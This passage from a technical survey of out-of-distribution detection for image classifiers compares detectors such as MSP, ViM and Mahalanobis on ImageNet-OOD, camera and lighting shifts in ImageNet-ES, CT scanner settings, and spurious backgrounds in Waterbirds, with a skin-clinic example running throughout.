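- ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features stray from the main directions of the training features;
- ASH-B and ReAct, which remove or cap some of the network's internal activations before computing a score.

The table gives the average AUROC for detecting new classes. In the last column, the in-distribution images are the paintings, cartoons and other renditions in ImageNet-R instead of ordinary photographs.

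| Detector | OpenImage-O against ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |

ViM beats MSP by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O, and ASH-B beats it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM only equals MSP, ASH-B falls slightly behind, and none of the eight alternatives to MSP beats it by even one point.

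To find out why, Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which the detectors disagreed most with MSP. ViM tended to flag images that resembled textures, and ASH-B tended to flag images of text. OpenImage-O seems to contain more of both, which would raise the two detectors' scores without making them better at recognising new classes. This explanation rests on a few extreme examples. ImageNet-OOD might also be harder, since MSP's score also drops by 4.8 points on it.

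To control for difficulty, Yang and colleagues divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, according to how closely the images resembled their nearest neighbours in ImageNet-1K. They measured resemblance with a separate network trained on other photographs without labels. When the groups were equally similar to ImageNet-1K, Energy, ViM and ReAct detected ImageNet-R's renditions of familiar objects more easily than ImageNet-OOD's photographs of new ones. For MSP, the difference was not statistically clear. The newer detectors therefore responded more to a change of style than to a change of subject. Some also responded to certain image corruptions even in networks with random weights.

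The last column of the table applies to systems that must accept the new style. ViM gives a rendition of a familiar object a higher anomaly score than a photograph of an unfamiliar one about 64% of the time. MSP performs close to chance, in line with the 47% that the *OpenOOD v1.5* results imply for a similar comparison.

When each detector's threshold is set to catch 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images, MSP also rejects 18% of the ImageNet photographs that the classifier labels correctly, and ViM rejects 22%. Among ImageNet-R images that the classifier labels correctly, MSP rejects 42% and ViM rejects 69%. These rejections are mistakes if the label list defines the reference, but if the system should only receive photographs, rejecting an ImageNet-R cartoon is correct, and ViM does this better than MSP.

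Yang and colleagues also tested a single photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 classified it correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and MSP, Energy, ViM and ReAct all rated it as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. When the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the ResNet-50 still classified it as an ostrich, with 98% confidence, but the familiarity ratings fell. MSP rated the zoomed image as more familiar than 95% of ImageNet-OOD, Energy 84%, ViM 62% and ReAct 61%. With a threshold that flags 75% of ImageNet-OOD, ViM and ReAct would therefore flag the zoomed ostrich, while MSP and Energy would accept it.

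Within ImageNet-21K, however, Long and colleagues found that covariate shift had much less effect than semantic shift, and that it usually made new classes slightly harder to detect. They suggest this is because ImageNet-21K contains few drastic changes of style. Together, the two studies suggest that modest differences in style matter little, while a change from photographs to drawings can matter more than a change of subject.

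### Why Max-Logit wins one task and loses the other

On ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit is slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes (AUROC of 80.5% against 79.8%) but worse at detecting failures (84.1% against 86.9%). Both tasks require a detector to flag every ImageNet-OOD image. They differ only on photographs of familiar classes that the classifier gets wrong, which the detector should accept in new-class detection and flag in failure detection.

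Yang and colleagues therefore split the comparison according to whether the classifier had labelled the familiar photograph correctly.

| Pair of images | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of Max-Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and correctly labelled, against new class | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| Familiar but mislabelled, against new class | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Familiar and correctly labelled, against familiar but mislabelled | 86.4% | 77.7% |

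The AUROC for new-class detection is an average of the first two rows, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. At 77% accuracy, this gives 0.77 × 86.9 + 0.23 × 54.7 = 79.5% for MSP and 80.7% for Max-Logit, close to the reported figures. Max-Logit's whole advantage comes from the second row, since it is no better than MSP at separating new classes from correctly classified photographs. It scores mislabelled photographs as more familiar, which helps new-class detection but hurts failure detection, where MSP beat all eight alternatives in every comparison.

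The way the two scores are calculated suggests why. Suppose a borderline lesion gets logits of 9 for melanoma, 8.8 for mole and 0 for keratosis, while a rash gets 1, 5 and 0. The MSP is 0.55 for the lesion and 0.98 for the rash, so the lesion looks more suspicious by MSP. The rash looks more suspicious by Max-Logit, because its largest logit is 5 and the lesion's is 9. MSP ignores the overall size of the logits because the softmax depends only on the differences between them. Max-Logit gives the right order for finding new classes, but if the task is to prevent wrong diagnoses, the lesion should be flagged as well, because the classifier gives melanoma and mole similar probabilities.

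Li and colleagues found the same weakness of MSP in real photographs. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several ImageNet classes, so more than one label fits and a classifier's uncertainty is reasonable. Uncertainty scores separated these pictures from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that Max-Logit and Energy tended to do best across a range of small datasets. They think this is because both scores keep information about the size of the feature vector, which was larger for familiar images than for new ones. On ImageNet-OOD, however, this information improves Max-Logit by less than a point and Energy hardly at all.

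### Features that a classifier never learned

All these scores depend on what the network has learned to represent. Ahmed and Courville imagine a training set in which only one kind of animal has fur. The classifier can recognise that animal by its fur alone, without learning its shape. It will do well on ordinary test images, but the scores will rate a furry animal of a quite different shape as in-distribution.

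Li and colleagues found a real case of this when they showed dogs to a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network separated its three classes with 95% accuracy, but that doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the Mahalanobis score did little better than guessing at detecting the dogs. In another test, they trained a small network on cars and trucks and showed it dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as for real trucks, so a confidence threshold could not separate the two.

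To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell a network's features for ImageNet-1K images from its features for images in an OOD set. They then tested it on other images from the same two sets. Ordinary detectors are not trained on the OOD images, so the oracle should show roughly the best result that the features allow. It made substantial errors on the harder sets. On ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC stayed below 95% even with features from the largest model they tried, which was trained on a huge collection of web images. A nonlinear classifier might reduce the remaining error, although Li and colleagues call it irreducible.

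The oracle may also be too optimistic. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, trained a similar linear classifier on the features of 11 ImageNet networks. Its average AUROC was 98.9% on new images from an OOD dataset it had trained on, but 91.7% when they withheld that whole dataset and trained on other OOD datasets instead. A score that used no OOD data reached 89.1%, so only about a quarter of the apparent gain from training on OOD data remained. On the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, the classifier did worse on a withheld OOD dataset (74.7%) than the score that used no OOD data (80.8%).

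Such a classifier therefore mostly learns to recognise particular datasets. The common origin of ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD should reduce this effect, but probably doesn't eliminate it. About 400 of the ImageNet-1K classes are animals and ImageNet-OOD has none, so an oracle could do considerably better just by recognising animals.

Adding a "none of these" label, the obvious remedy, has the same difficulty. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Wang and colleagues tested outlier exposure, a method that trains the classifier to give uncertain predictions on a collection of sample outliers. It was nearly perfect on small benchmarks but performed poorly on large ones. They attribute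 much of its success on the small benchmarks to overlap between the training outliers and the test images.

### How much this matters for larger networks

Defenders of these detectors can reply that a three-class network is an extreme case. A network that separates hundreds of classes must learn many more distinctions, some of which will also help with unseen classes. Li and colleagues accept that training on more classes and more varied images generally helps, but don't think it solves the problem.

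Some low scores also come from faults in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector that had an AUROC of 32.6% at recognising memos as a new class among scanned documents. The score was low because the network's training data included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector reached 91.1% and the plain Mahalanobis score reached 93.7%.

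But the same study found a case similar to that of the dogs. When the new class was newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, detectors given no examples of it had AUROCs of 51% to 60%, while a linear classifier trained with labels reached 88%. The network's features contained the information needed to separate the new class, but the detectors had no examples from which to determine which features to use.

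Recent work has made some progress on finding useful directions without OOD data. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) decompose a network's features into a large set of directions and pick the 16 that are most active for each class. When the classifier assigns an image to a class, they compute a Mahalanobis distance using only that class's directions and add it to the score of an existing detector. For example, an image classified as a cat is compared with real cats along the directions most active for cats. Adding this distance improved the near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks, which is evidence against the view that finding useful directions requires OOD images.

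Features from broader training may offer larger gains. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2, a large pretrained model, detected OOD images well without tuning, and that fine-tuning it on ImageNet-1K worsened results on three of four test sets. One would expect this if training on a fixed list of labels discards distinctions that aren't needed to tell those labels apart.

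Shin and Kim's method gives modest gains for an ordinary ImageNet classifier. With a ResNet-50, adding it to MSP raised near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 79.3% and lowered FPR@95 from 66% to 63%.

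## New sensors and lighting: the ImageNet-ES test

Whether the skin clinic should refuse images from a second dermatoscope depends on how many the classifier gets wrong, which depends on how the new device changes the images.

### How a camera forms an image

Light passes through the lens and hits a sensor, which converts it into an electrical signal. The camera's processor then reduces noise, adjusts the colours and writes the result to a file. Three settings control the strength of the signal:

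- Shutter speed is the time during which the sensor collects light. A longer time gives a brighter picture but blurs anything that moves.
- Aperture is the size of the opening in the lens. A wider opening, which has a lower f-number, lets in more light but keeps less of the scene's depth in focus.
- ISO is the sensor's sensitivity. A higher value brightens the picture but can add noise.

Processing cannot restore detail that the sensor never recorded. Suppose a sensor can record brightness only up to 1,000, and two neighbouring parts of a mole have brightnesses of 1,200 and 1,500. The sensor records 1,000 for both, so the border between them disappears. Darkening the image afterwards turns both parts the same shade of grey.

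Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested robustness by changing the light and the camera settings, whereas most tests edit finished image files. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, starts from 2,000 pictures in Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They showed each picture on a large screen in a dark room with two ceiling lamps and photographed it about 100 times.

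For each of the 1,000 test pictures, the camera took five shots on auto exposure and one at each of 27 manual settings, first with the lamps on and then with them off, which makes 64,000 captures. The 1,000 validation pictures were shot the same way but with 64 manual settings, which adds another 138,000.

The brightest manual test setting would give a signal about 160,000 times as strong as the darkest if the sensor had no upper limit. A shutter speed of 1/4 of a second collects 250 times as much light as 1/1000, an aperture of f/5 admits about ten times as much as f/16, and ISO 16000 is 64 times as sensitive as ISO 250. Some captures are so bright or dark that the object can't be seen.

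### Accuracy on the captures

| Network | Original pictures | Auto exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

EfficientNet-B0 is a small network and DINOv2-g a very large one. The last column uses the labels to pick the best setting afterwards, so it shows what was possible rather than what a working camera would achieve. Auto exposure did worse than the average manual setting for the two smaller networks. It aims for pictures that look good to people, which turned out to be a poor guide to what a network classifies well. Some captures from ResNet-50's best settings were so pale that a person would struggle to recognise the object, while the object was easy to recognise in some captures from its worst settings.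 Whether a person could recognise the object is therefore an unreliable test of which captures a system should accept.

All 202,000 captures are OOD if the reference is the original files, and none are if it is the label list. Neither definition works well for a system that is meant to avoid errors. EfficientNet-B0 classified 58% of the manual captures correctly, so flagging them all would discard those correct answers, while accepting them all would let through the 42% it got wrong. Accuracy also varies greatly between settings. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 was right on about 79.0% of the captures from its best settings and 4.5% of those from its worst, so flagging every capture is sensible for the worst settings but would discard mostly correct answers for the best.

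### Detector scores on the captures

Baek and colleagues tested five detectors on EfficientNet-B0: MSP, ReAct, ASH, ViM and ODIN, a refinement of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly changes the input. With MSP, ODIN and ViM, the original Tiny-ImageNet pictures had clearly different scores from the texture photographs that stood in for new classes. The ImageNet-ES captures had scores across the whole range, from the Tiny-ImageNet end to the texture end.

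This spread would be useful if the familiar-looking captures were the ones the network classified correctly. Baek and colleagues checked this by counting a capture as OOD only if the network misclassified it, which makes the task failure detection. MSP scores separated correctly classified captures from misclassified ones fairly clearly, but ViM scores for the two groups overlapped heavily. When they averaged the scores for each camera setting, the ViM averages even indicated greater familiarity as accuracy approached zero. This may be because an almost blank picture activates few features strongly, so its features deviate little from the usual pattern.

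On ImageNet-ES, MSP, ODIN and ReAct consistently beat ViM and ASH by F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms. But ViM beat the other four detectors on five sets of new classes. Baek and colleagues suggest that years of work on new classes may have made detectors worse at handling changes in lighting and sensors. However, their comparison changes the task as well as the images, and MSP was already the better failure detector on ImageNet-OOD, where the cameras had not changed.

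### Training for the new conditions

The most direct response is to make the classifier work on the new images. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and tested it on ordinary pictures, digitally corrupted pictures (ImageNet-C) and ImageNet-ES. Adding heavy digital alterations to the training images raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the training images with captures from the validation set raised ImageNet-ES accuracy to 55.8% without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures.

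Digital alterations can still be useful for this purpose. A ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained with the same alterations and on a larger collection of images scored 11 points higher on the manual captures than the standard version. But a model that does well on altered files may still do badly on a new device. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports that conventional stress tests on mammograms suggested minimal losses in performance, while images from different scanners caused substantial ones.

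### Recalibrating for a new scanner

A classifier that still ranks the right answer first may be far too confident on images from a new device, which would make any threshold on MSP unreliable. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) measured this in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, using photographs of five kinds of white blood cell. They trained a simple classifier on the features of each of 15 pretrained networks, using images from one laboratory dataset, and tested each classifier on three datasets from other equipment.

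On new images from the first dataset, the classifiers' average F1 score over the five cell types was between 0.98 and 0.997. On the other datasets, it fell by 34% to 72%. The calibration error, which is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.4 to 35 percentage points.

The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax. When Sharma and Tapadiva chose the constant using images from the original dataset, the error fell only from 35 points to 32, but it fell to 7 when they used labelled images from the new dataset. A clinic with a new scanner would therefore need to label some images from that scanner before it could trust the confidence scores. Temperature scaling also can't correct a wrong diagnosis, because it never changes which class has the highest probability.

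### Changing the camera settings

If the camera is still pointing at the scene, the system can take another picture. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lens, which photographs a scene at several camera settings and keeps the picture on which the classifier is most confident. Its confidence score is the same as MSP, but Lens uses it to choose between pictures of one scene rather than to reject any.

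Lens was tested on ImageNet-ES and on a new dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse. The new dataset contains 192,000 photographs of 1,000 pictures, taken under six lighting conditions. The pictures were printed because a screen gives off its own light. Averaged over 12 networks, Lens raised accuracy from 59.8% with auto exposure to 85.6% on ImageNet-ES, and from 34.2% to 59.8% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. Accuracy on the original pictures was 90.7%. Capturing all 27 photographs took 2.41 seconds. Using only the fastest settings cut this to 0.16 seconds, with little loss of accuracy on ImageNet-ES and a larger loss on ImageNet-ES Diverse.

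Baek and colleagues also tried choosing the picture by OOD score. With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-ES, four OOD scores gave accuracies of 47% to 53%, compared with 74% for confidence. None of the four beat using one well-chosen setting for every scene, which would have given 54%. With another network, choosing by ASH score gave an accuracy of 3.2%, compared with 62.0% for auto exposure.

Lens looks for the most confident answer among many, but a classifier can be confidently wrong about a badly exposed picture. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) addresses this problem in work on CLIP, which classifies an image by matching it with written descriptions. CLIP correctly classified 87.6% of the Tiny-ImageNet pictures, but with auto exposure its accuracy fell to 49.0% on ImageNet-ES and 37.7% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. Seven methods that adapt such a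 model to each finished image reached at most 58.2% and 41.7%, respectively.

Their own method, MVP, works as follows:

1. It photographs the scene at 27 settings.
2. It compares the mean and variance of each picture's features, in the first three layers of the network, with typical values for ImageNet pictures.
3. It keeps the five closest pictures and makes many crops and mirror images of each.
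4. It discards all but the 3% of these versions with the least uncertain predictions, and the rest vote on the class.

MVP reached 87.9% on ImageNet-ES and 67.3% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. On ImageNet-ES, most of the gain came from having several exposures, since five random settings already gave 86.5%. The choices of settings and layers both mattered more on ImageNet-ES Diverse. Random settings gave 61.9%, and comparing features from the last layer instead of the first three reduced MVP's accuracy to 20.0%. Im and colleagues attribute this drop to later layers mainly representing a picture's subject, which may also help explain why detectors that use late features did badly on the ImageNet-ES captures.

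### How much depends on the test set-up

These gains depend on how badly auto exposure performs, and its poor performance may be partly a product of the test. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) reprinted 20 of the ImageNet-ES Diverse pictures and photographed them with a different camera, varying the print size and zoom. They also photographed scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars. The table gives average accuracy over 12 network configurations. The last column counts a picture as correct if the network got it right at any manual setting.

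| Captures | Auto exposure | Lens | Right at any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse, same 20 pictures | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |
| Four scale models | 62.5% | 51.4% | 97.9% |

Lens had no advantage in any of the five new set-ups. Enlarging the print raised auto-exposure accuracy by more than 25 points, so part of what looked like a sensor shift was detail lost in printing and rephotographing. Yuan and colleagues also noticed that the auto-exposure pictures in ImageNet-ES Diverse were often dark. One explanation they suggest is that the camera set its exposure for a large white page around a small picture, but they could not check this without the uncropped photographs.

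The results are strong evidence against treating the original gain as a general property of Lens, although the sample was only twenty pictures and four scale models, and none of the new set-ups used the original camera or lamps. Yuan and colleagues take the last column to suggest that better control of the camera could still help a lot. That column probably overstates the potential, because the scale models had 288 manual settings and a network with that many attempts will sometimes be right by luck. Having so many attempts also gives Lens more chances to find a confident mistake.

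Lens and MVP also need a camera that the system controls and a scene that stays still. A hospital can't rescan a patient 27 times to find the settings that best suit the model. If it can't retrain or recalibrate the model either, it can only detect unsuitable scans and reject them.

### CT scans with different scanner settings

In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can do this for CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. The models predict how a patient's risk changes over time for four outcomes, such as death or the spread of the cancer to distant parts of the body. The researchers divided the scans by four scanner settings: pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and X-ray tube current. For slice thickness, for example, they trained on 2 mm slices and treated 2.5 mm slices as OOD. Each test set had 100 patients.

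They measured accuracy with the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient whose event came first. Random guessing gives 50%. The index was lower on the OOD scans in all 16 combinations of setting and outcome, by an average of nine points. The drop ranged from 0.1 points, for slice thickness and death, to 30 points, for exposure time and distant spread, where the index fell from 89% to 59%.

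The larger losses are uncertain because only about 12% of patients, roughly a dozen in each test set, had distant spread recorded. Patients scanned at different settings may also have differed in other ways, since the scans date from 2005 to 2017. Still, a fall across all 16 combinations is hard to explain by chance alone, even though the combinations share patients.

The detectors barely distinguished unfamiliar scans from familiar ones. Averaged over the 16 combinations, MSP had an AUROC of 52% and Energy 43%, which is worse than guessing. Both scores treat larger logits as a sign of a more familiar input, but in a survival model the logits describe risk over time, and the familiar scans tended to have more negative ones. Zhao and colleagues also tried HazardDev, a score designed for survival models, which reached 58%. It adds up how far a patient's predicted risk exceeds the training average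 at each point in time, so a very ill patient scanned in the usual way would also get a high score, which is a drawback in a clinic.

HazardDev's detection performance was also almost unrelated to the loss of accuracy, with a rank correlation of only 0.05 across the 16 combinations. A hospital would therefore learn almost nothing from the score about which scanner settings are safe.

### Checking the file header and the batch

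Zhao and colleagues divided the scans using settings from the DICOM header, the block of information that a medical scanner stores with each image, so they did not need a detector. A rule that flags any slice thickness other than 2 mm would separate their two groups perfectly. But the models received scans that the researchers had resampled to a common resolution, which removes some of the evidence about the original settings.

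Ordinary photographs can carry similar information in their Exif tags, including the camera's maker and model, ISO, shutter speed and aperture. A clinic can list the devices and settings on which it has validated its classifier and check each new file against that list. The first image from the second dermatoscope would then trigger an alert.

The image itself often contains the same information, but it is harder to extract. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) covered 95% of each photograph and trained classifiers to identify the camera's maker from a network's features of what remained. With the best networks, the classifiers were right more than 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine makers. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found that most of the networks it tested grouped microscope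 slides by scanner instead of by specimen. In the blood-cell images of Sharma and Tapadiva, a simple classifier identified the source dataset 99.7% of the time, even when every source had equal numbers of each cell type.

All of these classifiers had labelled examples from each device, but a clinic has none from a scanner it has not yet used. A general OOD score also has to distinguish the device's effect from ordinary differences between patients.

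Comparing a whole batch with the reference makes this easier if the new device shifts all of its images in the same direction. Sharma and Tapadiva found that the largest measurable effect of changing equipment was a shift in the average value of each feature. But a batch's average also depends on which classes it contains. Subtracting that average to correct for new equipment improved accuracy on batches with a balanced mix of cells but reduced it on realistic batches, where one cell type, the neutrophil, dominated. Averaging within each predicted cell type first, and then across types, improved accuracy on average in every mix they tried. They recommend batches of more than 32 cells. A batch test for new equipment could use the same two-step average to avoid raising an alarm whenever neutrophils become more common.

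A header check works on a single file and does not depend on the mix of patients, but software may have removed the tags, and the tags don't describe the lighting in the room. In ImageNet-ES, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by up to 18 points at the same camera setting. An unfamiliar header entry also doesn't mean that the model will fail. In *CURE-OOD*, for example, thicker slices hardly affected the predictions of death. The clinic would still have to label a sample of images from the new device to decide whether to accept images from it. A batch test can detect some changes that don't alter the header, such as the slow dimming of a dermatoscope lamp.

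## Changed backgrounds and stray objects: birds and skin lesions

A file header can identify a new scanner, but it can't show that someone drew on the patient's skin before taking the photograph. The device, the settings and the type of lesion may all be familiar while something else in the picture is not. The right response depends on what has changed:

- If a known object appears on an unusual background, such as a duck in a forest, its label is still on the list, so the system should usually classify it.
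- If a familiar background appears without the object, such as a lake with no birds, no label fits and a detector should flag the image.
- If a known object appears beside something foreign, such as a mole next to a line of ink, a detector should flag the image if the foreign object can mislead the model.

### A waterbird in a forest

Most experiments on backgrounds use Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another collection. The classifier labels each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

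In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the number of training images in each group:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background is therefore a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on each background.

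A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% accuracy on a mix of images like the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. The average barely reflects such failures because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images. A model could get all of them wrong and still be right 98.8% of the time.

A waterbird in a forest is in-distribution by label, and also by source, since the training set has 56 such images. Flagging it would stop some errors, but a better-trained model can avoid many of them. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested, instead minimises the loss on the group with the highest loss. A large network can fit every training image perfectly, which leaves no worst group to improve, so they also added a strong penalty on large weights. Accuracy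 on the worst group rose to 84.6%, and the average fell only to 96.6%. The method requires background labels for the training images.

Another option is to change the backgrounds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses an image generator to make four versions of each training image that have new backgrounds but keep the original class label. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) also changes backgrounds to make classifiers more robust.

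Larger and more general models still have some of this problem. *SpurLens* (2025) asked several language models that accept images whether a picture contained a waterbird, and spurious cues significantly affected every model's performance. It cautions that some errors may occur because the pasted pictures look artificial.

### An empty lake

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested detectors on land and water scenes without birds. They call such images spurious OOD because each contains the background associated with a class but no object from that class. For comparison, they also used house numbers and two sets of unrelated scenes, which contain neither.

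They built three versions of the training set, with 50%, 70% or 90% of each kind of bird on its usual background. At 50%, the background gives no information about the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version and scored the images with Energy, with these results:

| Birds on their usual background | Empty scenes: FPR@95 | Empty scenes: AUROC | Unrelated images: FPR@95 | Unrelated images: AUROC |
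|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 88.5% | 19.2% | 92.8% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 81.0% | 37.4% | 92.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 79.8% | 51.3% | 86.8% |

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation between background and label severely worsens detection of both kinds of image. The evidence is stronger for the unrelated images than for the empty scenes. For the empty scenes, FPR@95 rose by about 14 points, but its standard deviation across training runs was about 12 points, and there were only four runs per version. The detector also accepted 60% of the empty scenes when the background was useless for predicting the label, so some of the difficulty must have another cause, perhaps that a picture of an empty lake shares most of its content with a picture of a duck on a lake.

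However, the classifier relied on the background. It labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds.

To see how this affects confidence scores, suppose a classifier adds a number a for the bird to a number b for the background, and computes the probability of "waterbird" as 1/(1 + e^−(a+b)). Let a be 3 for a duck and 0 if there is no bird, and let b be 3 for water and −3 for forest.

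- A duck on a lake has a total of 6 and a probability of 99.8%.
- An empty lake has a total of 3 and a probability of 95%.
- A duck in a forest has a total of 0 and a probability of 50%.

Any MSP threshold low enough to accept the duck in the forest will also accept the empty lake, although the system should accept the duck and reject the lake. Ming and colleagues prove a general version of this for normally distributed features. If a classifier uses the background at all, for any confidence level below 100%, some input with no relevant object will reach that level. If the classifier ignored the background, the empty lake would get 50% and the duck in the forest 95%.

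Scores based on internal features helped much more with unrelated images than with empty scenes. With 70% of birds on their usual background, the Mahalanobis score accepted 0.8% of the unrelated images, compared with 48% for MSP. For empty scenes, the rates were 69% and 75%, respectively.

### Later tests of empty backgrounds

Four years later, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues repeated the test in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), with 11 existing detectors and a new one of their own, SPROD. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 without training it further on the birds, and added four datasets in which the OOD images share a misleading feature with the familiar ones. One contains photographs of things like bird feeders without birds, which ImageNet classifiers tend to label as hummingbirds. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors. "Nearest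 neighbour" measures the distance from an image's features to those of the closest training images.

| Familiar classes | OOD images | MSP | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | Empty land and water scenes | 62.3% | 90.2% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| City and country cars | Scenes with another object but no car | 38.5% | 91.8% | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Blond and non-blond hair | Bald men | 46.0% | 57.8% | 54.5% | 61.6% |
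| 24 kinds of animal | Two other kinds in similar settings | 79.7% | 62.9% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Bird feeders and other misleading features alone | 83.1% | 58.4% | 77.4% | 85.3% |

MSP again did poorly on Waterbirds, but nearest-neighbour distance nearly solved the same problem. The choice of network probably explains much of the difference from the 2021 results. Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for scores based on features. This is consistent with the experiments on dogs and trucks, in which a network trained on a few classes did not learn features that would have distinguished new ones.

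The way Waterbirds was made may also partly explain the near-perfect scores on it. Every bird picture is a composite, while the empty scenes are ordinary photographs, so a detector could respond partly to traces of the pasting. The car dataset partly tests this, because its OOD scenes also contain a pasted object, and nearest-neighbour distance still reached 91% there.

A single average for all waterbirds mostly reflects waterbirds on water. SPROD therefore finds the training images that lie closer to another class's average than to their own, such as ducks in forests, and gives them a separate average. It then reassigns each training image to the nearest average for its class, recomputes the averages and scores new images by distance to the nearest one. SPROD did only slightly better than nearest-neighbour distance on Waterbirds and seven points better on bald men, where it still accepted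 94% of the OOD images at the usual threshold.

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) ran the empty-scene test on CLIP. Zohrabi and colleagues give its AUROC as 98.4%, but note that this version of the test involves no training on Waterbirds. CLIP therefore had no chance to learn the dataset's link between birds and backgrounds.

### Background pixels and density scores

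Backgrounds can also mislead a detector trained without class labels. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a generative model on Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey pictures of clothes on black backgrounds, and tested it on handwritten digits, also on black. The model assigned higher density to the digits than to the clothes, so using low density to detect the digits gave an AUROC of only 9%.

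The model predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and an image's log density is the sum of the log probabilities of all its pixels. A black pixel surrounded by black is easy to predict, so it lowers the total very little. Suppose each of the 784 pixels in an image has a probability of 0.99 if it belongs to the background and 0.05 if it belongs to a piece of clothing. A shirt with 400 background pixels and 384 clothing pixels then has a log density of about −4 − 1,150 = −1,154. A digit might have 650 background pixels and 134 stroke pixels. Even if each stroke pixel has a probability of only 0.01, the digit's log density is about −7 − 617 = −624, which is higher than the shirt's because more of the image is black background.

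Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the log density their model gave an image and the image's share of black pixels. To correct for this, they trained a second model on images in which they replaced a random share of the pixels. This noise destroys the shapes of the clothes but preserves the general statistics of the background. They then subtracted the second model's log density from the first's.

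In the example, both models give background pixels a probability of 0.99, so those pixels add nothing to the score. If the second model gives clothing pixels a probability of 0.02, the shirt's score is 384 × ln(0.05/0.02), or about 352. If both models give the digit's strokes the same probability, the digit's score is 0.

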